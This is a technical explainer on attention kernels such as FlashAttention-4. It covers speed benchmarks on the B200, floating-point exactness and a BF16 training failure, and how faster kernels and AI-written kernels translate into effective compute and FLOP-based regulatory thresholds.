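They compared the kernel with FlashAttention-4 on a B200, with d = 128 and six text lengths from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens.

| Pass | Speed relative to FlashAttention-4 |
|---|---|
| Dense forward | +13.0% |
| Dense backward | +10.4% |
| Causal forward | −1.5% |
| Causal backward | +8.0% |
| Average of all 24 cases | +7.3% |

The forward pass gains nothing in causal attention, which most language models use. Each causal query has fewer keys to process, so the kernel has less other matrix work to do while it prepares the weights. In one profiled run of dense attention, the matrix units were busy for 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so better scheduling could raise throughput by at most another 3.7 percent.

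The 13 percent also overstates the saving from dropping the rescaling, because the dense kernel's exponentials take less compute and its schedule is different too. Stashuk and colleagues have not measured these changes separately or released the code.

The best evidence on whether rescaling is still necessary comes from AMD's kernel, which still needs to rescale on the video model Wan2.2, though very rarely. Wu and colleagues freeze the maximum after the first block and rescale only if a later score's exponential is more than 2³² times that of the frozen maximum. Across 3,200 attention calls from Wan2.2, this check triggered on 0.063 percent of blocks on average and on 0.67 percent in the worst call. When they switched the check off for the five calls with the most rescaling, every version of the kernel returned NaN.

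### What "exact" means on a computer

The identity behind online softmax is exact for real numbers, but computers round after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. For example, BF16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so it can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 twice, one step at a time, gives 256, while adding the two 1s together first and then adding 256 gives 258.

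Attention kernels keep their sums in 32 bits, which makes such differences much smaller. Still, changing the block size, how the keys are split among processors or when the rescaling happens can change the last digits. The rescaling need not add any rounding error. When AMD's kernel raises its reference, it rounds the increase in the base-two exponent up to a whole number, so it multiplies the old sums by an exact power of two.

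The backward pass of FlashAttention-4 can give different results for the same input, because several processors add to the same query's gradient in whatever order they finish. An optional deterministic mode fixes the order, and the blog post *FlashAttention-4* reports that it reaches up to 85 to 90 percent of the normal speed.

These errors are usually small. Stashuk and colleagues compared FlashAttention-4 in BF16 with a 32-bit reference and found that the output's relative error was at most about 0.24 percent for dense attention.

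### A training failure in BF16

Small errors can still ruin a training run if they are all in the same direction. For over two years, users reported that when GPT-2 models were trained in BF16 with FlashAttention, the loss could suddenly explode after several thousand steps. Standard attention or 32-bit arithmetic prevented this. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, reproduced the failure in a 12-layer GPT-2. They replayed the same training data in the same order each time, so they could change one part of the calculation and see whether the failure went away.

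Training still failed when the block size was set to the full length of the text, which leaves a single block and nothing to rescale. Computing the attention output in 32 bits made training stable, and it was enough to compute only the product of the weights and values in 32 bits. Calculating Dᵢ, the row sum in the backward pass, from the softmax weights also made training stable. FlashAttention normally calculates Dᵢ from the output, so a rounding error in the output carries over into the gradients.

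Qiu and Yao traced the error to attention weights that equal exactly 1. The largest score in a row always has this weight before normalization, and when several scores tie for the maximum, the kernel adds their values without scaling them down. In the part of the output they examined, most of these values were negative, and their sums tended to round away from zero. In one addition, −4.704 was rounded to −4.719. The gradient dO was negative in the same places, so the errors in Dᵢ were mostly positive and did not cancel. Over successive training steps, these errors pushed the parameters that produce the queries in a similar direction until training collapsed.

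The remedy also uses the freedom to choose the shift. When several scores tie for the maximum, Qiu and Yao subtract twice the maximum if it is positive and zero if it is negative. Every weight is then below 1, and in exact arithmetic the output is unchanged. With this change, training did not collapse for the small GPT-2 over 600,000 steps with each of two optimizers, or for a medium-sized one over 100,000 steps.

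The number format is therefore mainly at fault, since the failure occurs without any rescaling and disappears when the output has 32 bits. FlashAttention contributes through its shortcut for Dᵢ, which makes the gradients depend on the rounded output. Stashuk and colleagues' kernel avoids this dependence for the first 128 queries of a causal sequence by calculating Dᵢ from the weights. Qiu and Yao studied one failure in GPT-2 and leave open whether the same mechanism affects other architectures, much larger models or 8-bit training.

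### Where kernels stop being exact

The GPU's built-in exponential instruction is itself an approximation, with a relative error of up to about 0.00001 percent, so a sensible test of exactness is whether a kernel's approximation is still noticeable after rounding. Rounding the weights to BF16 for the matrix units can change a number by 0.39 percent, while the polynomial in FlashAttention-4 is off by at most 0.009 percent. After rounding, the polynomial agrees with the hardware instruction to within one unit in the last digit on 99 percent of inputs, so it is fair to call FlashAttention-4 exact.

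The dense kernel from Meta and Colfax fails this test. Its exponentials are between 4.4 and 6.9 percent too large. Normalization cancels the part of the error that all the weights share, but not the part that varies between them. The largest relative error in the output was 0.52 percent, about twice that of FlashAttention-4, and the error in the query gradient was about six times as large.

Error from approximating the exponential matters less when the inputs are already rounded to low precision. Wu and colleagues replace the curve between successive powers of two with a straight line, a method from Schraudolph (1999). In BF16, their complete softmax adds an error of 1.8 percent. Rounding the inputs to 8 bits causes an error of 5.4 percent by itself, and rounding them to 4 bits causes 20 percent. Their softmax adds at most 0.3 percentage points to these errors.

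Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski (2026), in *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs*, tested how coarsely the exponential can be computed before a language model's predictions get worse. They modified FlashAttention-4 to round every exponential to either 1 or 1.5 times a power of two, which can put a weight off by as much as 26 percent. With 8-bit inputs and about 8,000 tokens, the forward pass ran 12.4 percent faster for causal attention and 25.8 percent faster for dense attention. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 0.09 to 0.49 percent in five models. However, the perplexity tests used texts of about 2,000 tokens and BF16, a format in which the causal speed-up was only 5.4 percent. Their kernel keeps the running maximum, which their other experiments suggest is useful because coarse steps do less harm when they are finest near the largest score.

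Hu goes furthest, turning scores directly into 4-bit weights that can take only eight values within each block, apart from a shared scale. The forward pass for dense attention runs up to 2.13 times as fast as in BF16, but its output has a relative error of about 34 percent on random inputs. An image classifier still kept its accuracy of 88.5 percent at 4,096 tokens, though about one prediction in 22 changed. Every training run that Hu tried with 4-bit weights and values diverged, so the longer runs used 8 bits for both.

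## How much effective compute does a faster attention kernel add?

A faster attention kernel reduces only the part of training time spent on attention. In 2022 and 2023, FlashAttention and FlashAttention-2 made whole training runs 1.15 to 3.5 times as fast, depending on sequence length and the software they replaced. A kernel that improves on today's best by a few percent saves about 1 percent of training time. Whether the speedup counts as more compute or better software depends on the unit of measurement.

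### Three measures of computing power

A training run's effective compute is the amount of computing an older method would need for the same result. If a new design reaches a given quality with half the operations, a run of 10²⁴ FLOPs (floating-point operations) has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

A kernel has different effects on the FLOPs performed, the chip-hours used and the effective compute. For any training run,

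effective compute = H · R · u · a

where H is the number of chip-hours, R is a chip's peak number of operations per hour, u is the utilization, and a is the number of operations the older method would need for each one performed now. The first three factors multiply to give the FLOPs performed.

A faster exact kernel raises utilization, u, but leaves a unchanged, because the model and the data are the same and each operation achieves as much as before. Suppose a new kernel raises utilization from 40 to 50 percent, and a company runs the same chips for the same time. An analyst who measures compute in FLOPs will record the whole 25 percent gain as physical compute, while one who measures it in chip-hours will record it all as software progress. Both get the right total, but an analyst who multiplies the growth in FLOPs by the software progress per chip-hour counts the kernel twice.

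| Base | Physical compute | Software progress | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | × 1.25 | × 1 | × 1.25 |
| Chip-hours | × 1 | × 1.25 | × 1.25 |
| Mixed (wrong) | × 1.25 | × 1.25 | × 1.56 |

Recomputation in the backward pass complicates the FLOP count because it adds operations that don't benefit the model, so model FLOP utilization counts only the operations that the model's formula requires. In *FlashAttention-2*, Dao counts the recomputed matrix product in the kernel benchmarks but not in the whole-model benchmarks.

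### Whole training runs in 2022 and 2023

Dao and colleagues trained BERT-large on 512-token texts with eight A100s. FlashAttention reached the target accuracy in 17.4 minutes, compared with 20.0 minutes for the NVIDIA code that had set the speed record. Training GPT-2 small with a context of 1,024 tokens took 9.5 days with HuggingFace's software, 4.7 days with NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and 2.7 days with FlashAttention. FlashAttention was therefore 3.5 times as fast as HuggingFace's software and 1.7 times as fast as Megatron-LM. The second figure is the better guide because Megatron-LM was the faster baseline. All three versions ended with the same perplexity, 18.2, as expected if the kernel changes only the speed.

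Dao later measured the training speed of a GPT-style model with 1.3 billion parameters, also on eight A100s. The speeds are in trillions of model FLOPs per second per chip.

| Text length (tokens) | Without FlashAttention | FlashAttention | FlashAttention-2 | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 142 | 189 | 196 | 1.38 |
| 8,192 | 72 | 170 | 220 | 3.06 |

The gain is much larger for long texts because attention is a larger part of the work. Dao counts the operations for one text of N tokens as

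6 · N · parameters + 12 · layers · width · N²

where the width is the length of the vector that represents each token between layers. The first term covers the multiplications by the model's weights and the second covers attention. With 24 layers and a width of 2,048, attention accounts for about 13 percent of the operations at 2,048 tokens and 38 percent at 8,192.

These shares alone are too small to explain the speed-ups. If attention had taken 13 percent of the training time, removing it entirely would have made training only 1.15 times as fast. But standard attention runs slowly, so its share of the time is larger than its share of the arithmetic. Going from 142 to 196 trillion operations per second cuts the training time by 28 percent, so if only the attention code changed, attention must have taken at least 28 percent of the original training time. By the same reasoning, it took at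 least 67 percent at 8,192 tokens.

The formula also counts the whole score matrix, although a causal kernel can skip nearly half of it. Dao notes that one could halve the attention term but keeps the formula for consistency with other work. Halving the term would lower attention's share to 7 and 24 percent, and the highest speed in the table from 220 to 178 trillion operations per second, or from 71 to 57 percent of the A100's peak. The speed-ups would stay the same, since both sides of each comparison use the same formula.

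### What a better kernel adds today

If attention takes a share s of the training time and a new kernel is k times as fast, training as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If attention takes 20 percent of a training step, the fixed-shift kernel from Meta and Colfax, which averaged 7.3 percent faster than FlashAttention-4, would make training 1.014 times as fast and save 1.4 percent of the time. For a language model with causal attention, the saving would be closer to 1 percent because the kernel's causal forward pass is slightly slower than FlashAttention-4's.

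Further speedups are also limited because utilization cannot exceed 100 percent. FlashAttention-4 reaches 71 percent of the B200's peak, so no kernel that performs the same operations in the same number format can be more than 1.4 times as fast on that chip. If attention takes 20 percent of training time, a kernel at 100 percent utilization would make training 1.06 times as fast. The practical limit is probably lower. Dao wrote in 2023 that well-optimized matrix multiplication reaches 80 to 90 percent of a chip's peak, and an attention kernel at that level would be 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as FlashAttention-4. Kernels can exceed these limits by using 4-bit numbers, which raises the peak rate, or by skipping some of the scores, which reduces the number of operations.

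The 20 percent is only an assumption, and the true share depends on the model. A standard Transformer has about 12 · layers · width² parameters, which reduces attention's share of the operations to

N / (N + 6 · width)

At a fixed text length, wider models therefore gain less from a faster kernel. A model six times as wide as the one in the table would spend less than 3 percent of its operations on attention at 2,048 tokens, and half at about 74,000 tokens.

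### Longer texts for the same cost

A developer can also use the saved time to process longer texts. Attention's time per token grows in proportion to the text length, so a kernel twice as fast can handle texts twice as long in the same time per token. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 small this way.

| Software | Text length (tokens) | Perplexity | Training time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 1,024 | 18.2 | 4.7 |
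| FlashAttention | 1,024 | 18.2 | 2.7 |
| FlashAttention | 2,048 | 17.6 | 3.0 |
| FlashAttention | 4,096 | 17.5 | 3.6 |

With four times the context length, the model using FlashAttention had a perplexity 0.7 points lower than the Megatron-LM baseline and still trained 1.3 times as fast. Most of the perplexity improvement came from the first doubling of context length.

The gain in effective compute depends on how long the older software would have needed to reach a perplexity of 17.5, which can be roughly estimated from the same experiments. With Megatron-LM, the larger GPT-2 medium took 11.5 days to reach a perplexity of 14.3. Interpolating between the two model sizes on a logarithmic scale gives about 5.4 days for 17.5, so the version with 4,096 tokens multiplies effective compute by about 1.5. That is less than the factor of 1.7 from keeping the texts short and finishing sooner.

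Average perplexity is a poor measure of what a model gains from longer context. In the Path-X test, a model must decide whether a path connects two points in an image, given as a sequence of about 16,000 pixels. Earlier Transformers had either run out of memory or done no better than guessing, while the one with FlashAttention scored 61.4 percent. No finite multiplier describes that change if the older method fails at any compute budget. On other tasks, the benefit is irregular. In classifying court cases, accuracy rose from 72.2 to 80.7 as the text length grew from 512 to 8,192 tokens, then slipped to 79.2 at 16,384. A single multiplier for longer context would have to average over such tasks, so its value would depend mostly on which tasks were included.

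### How researchers classify the gain

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress leaves out kernels almost entirely. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used over 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. They mention FlashAttention as an example of innovation, but they approximate training compute as 6 · parameters · training tokens, which omits utilization, chip-hours and the attention term. A kernel that lets the same chips process more tokens therefore counts as growth in physical compute. Only the indirect gain from longer texts could count as algorithmic progress, through lower perplexity.

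Their central estimate of one doubling every 8.4 months is still useful for comparison. At that rate, the 3.06-fold speed-up at 8,192 tokens equals about 14 months of algorithmic progress, the 1.38-fold speed-up at 2,048 tokens about 4 months, and the 1.4 percent saving from the present-day example about five days.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) ask whether algorithms can keep improving when compute is scarce. They call an innovation "compute-independent" if it helps about equally at small and large scale, and they classify FlashAttention mainly as compute-independent because it saved time and memory at every text length tested. They define the compute-equivalent gain as the ratio of compute that two methods need to reach the same performance. They estimate compute from the number of parameters used per step and the number of steps. FlashAttention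 changes neither, so its formal gain is 1, but they also report a practical speed-up of 2 to 4 times.

That range comes from comparisons with PyTorch's standard attention and is too high for whole training runs. In the paper's own experiments, FlashAttention cut training from 106 to 83 minutes for a model with about 50 million parameters, a speed-up of 1.3, and from 484 to 320 minutes for one with about 110 million, a speed-up of 1.5. The formal gain was 1.06 for the smaller model and 1.00 for the larger. Since FlashAttention computes the same function as standard attention, the smaller model's 6 percent gain is probably noise between runs.

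"Compute-independent" fairly describes the kernel, which is useful at any compute budget. The term is less accurate for the whole-model gain, which rises with text length and falls with model width.

In the more recent *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues account for a total gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' trend implies. They trained small models with and without particular innovations and extrapolated to larger amounts of compute. The extrapolation is long, since their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters. Measured logarithmically, 88 percent of the gain comes from two changes whose benefit grows with scale: the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to Transformers, and a better balance between model size and training data. They exclude FlashAttention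 from their measure because it saves time and energy without reducing the number of FLOPs.

Gundlach and colleagues also show that the measured rate of progress depends on the reference method. The same is true of the measured gain from a kernel. In Dao's table, FlashAttention-2 at 8,192 tokens is 3.06 times as fast as the version without FlashAttention, but only 1.29 times as fast as FlashAttention. A company that already uses FlashAttention gains only the smaller factor by switching.

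All three papers thus measure algorithmic progress per FLOP, and their totals exclude the direct speed-up from a faster kernel. Forecasts that start from FLOPs can use these totals directly, but those that start from the number of chips have to add the change in utilization separately.

### Attention kernels written by AI

AI systems can now write attention kernels in days that run faster than the best human-made ones. In *AVO* (Chen, Ye et al., 2026), NVIDIA let a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 work on a B200 kernel for seven days without human intervention. The agent tried over 500 ideas and kept 40 successive versions. The kernel's causal forward pass was 5.0 to 10.5 percent faster than FlashAttention-4, but only 0.4 to 3.5 percent faster than NVIDIA's cuDNN. The fastest version performed 1,668 trillion operations per second. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the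 chip's 16-bit peak as 2,250 trillion, so the agent's kernel reached 74 percent utilization.

In *CAKE*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a purpose-built programming language and a compiler that locates errors and bottlenecks. The agents could read FlashAttention-4's code. On one test case with 8,192 tokens and dense attention, the agents' forward pass was 0.45 percent faster and their backward pass was 4.7 percent faster.

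*Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains. People steered a coding agent with short questions, such as whether a claimed limit came from the hardware or from the agent's own design. Over 16 sessions, they sent 162 messages and the agent made about 11,500 tool calls. The resulting forward kernel for Blackwell, the generation of chips that includes the B200, was on average 1.46 times as fast as FlashAttention-4. This is consistent with the ceiling of 1.4 because the average covers many unusual cases in which FlashAttention-4 runs far below its best utilization. On workloads taken from production, the new kernel was 1.10 times as fast. The paper also cites a 32 percent speed-up of a FlashAttention kernel by AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind.

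The benchmarks for the three new kernels cover only the kernels themselves, so we have to calculate the effect on training time. We again assume that attention takes 20 percent of a training step, and that the forward pass takes two-sevenths of the attention time, matching its share of the matrix products.

| Kernel | Forward gain over FlashAttention-4 | Backward gain | Training time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
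| Chen and colleagues, best causal case | 10.5% | none | 0.5% |
| Ye and colleagues, one dense case | 0.45% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Oliaro and colleagues, production workloads | 10% | none | 0.5% |

The savings are small because two of the kernels speed up only the forward pass. Running a model requires no backward pass, so these kernels help more with running models than with training them. The agents may save more compute by writing kernels quickly. According to Oliaro and colleagues, expert teams still need months to write a leading kernel for each new generation of chips. If an agent does it in a week, the chips run at low utilization for less of their lifespan.

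### Legal thresholds in FLOPs

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. A faster kernel does not lower a model's count, because the model still needs the same operations, but it lets fewer chips reach the threshold in a given time. At the speeds in Dao's table for 2,048-token sequences, a 100-day run of 10²⁵ FLOPs would take about 8,200 A100s without FlashAttention and 5,900 with FlashAttention-2. For 8,192-token sequences, it would take about 16,100 and 5,300. A model that large would be much wider than the one Dao tested, so the real difference at these sequence lengths would be smaller.

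The operation count depends on which operations are included. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, including FlashAttention's recomputed operations would raise the total by about 2 percent at 2,048 tokens and 6 percent at 8,192. Leaving out the masked half of the score matrix would lower it by 7 and 19 percent. For a model near the threshold, whether masked scores are counted could therefore matter more than whether recomputation is counted.

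A better kernel partly offsets limits on chips, such as export controls, because it gets more training out of each chip a country or company already has. Sanderson and colleagues cite FlashAttention among the innovations that would let models keep improving under such limits, and conclude that hardware controls alone cannot stop progress. Attention kernels have little room left to improve. On the B200, exact attention in 16 bits could become at most 1.4 times faster, and training as a whole would speed up by much less.
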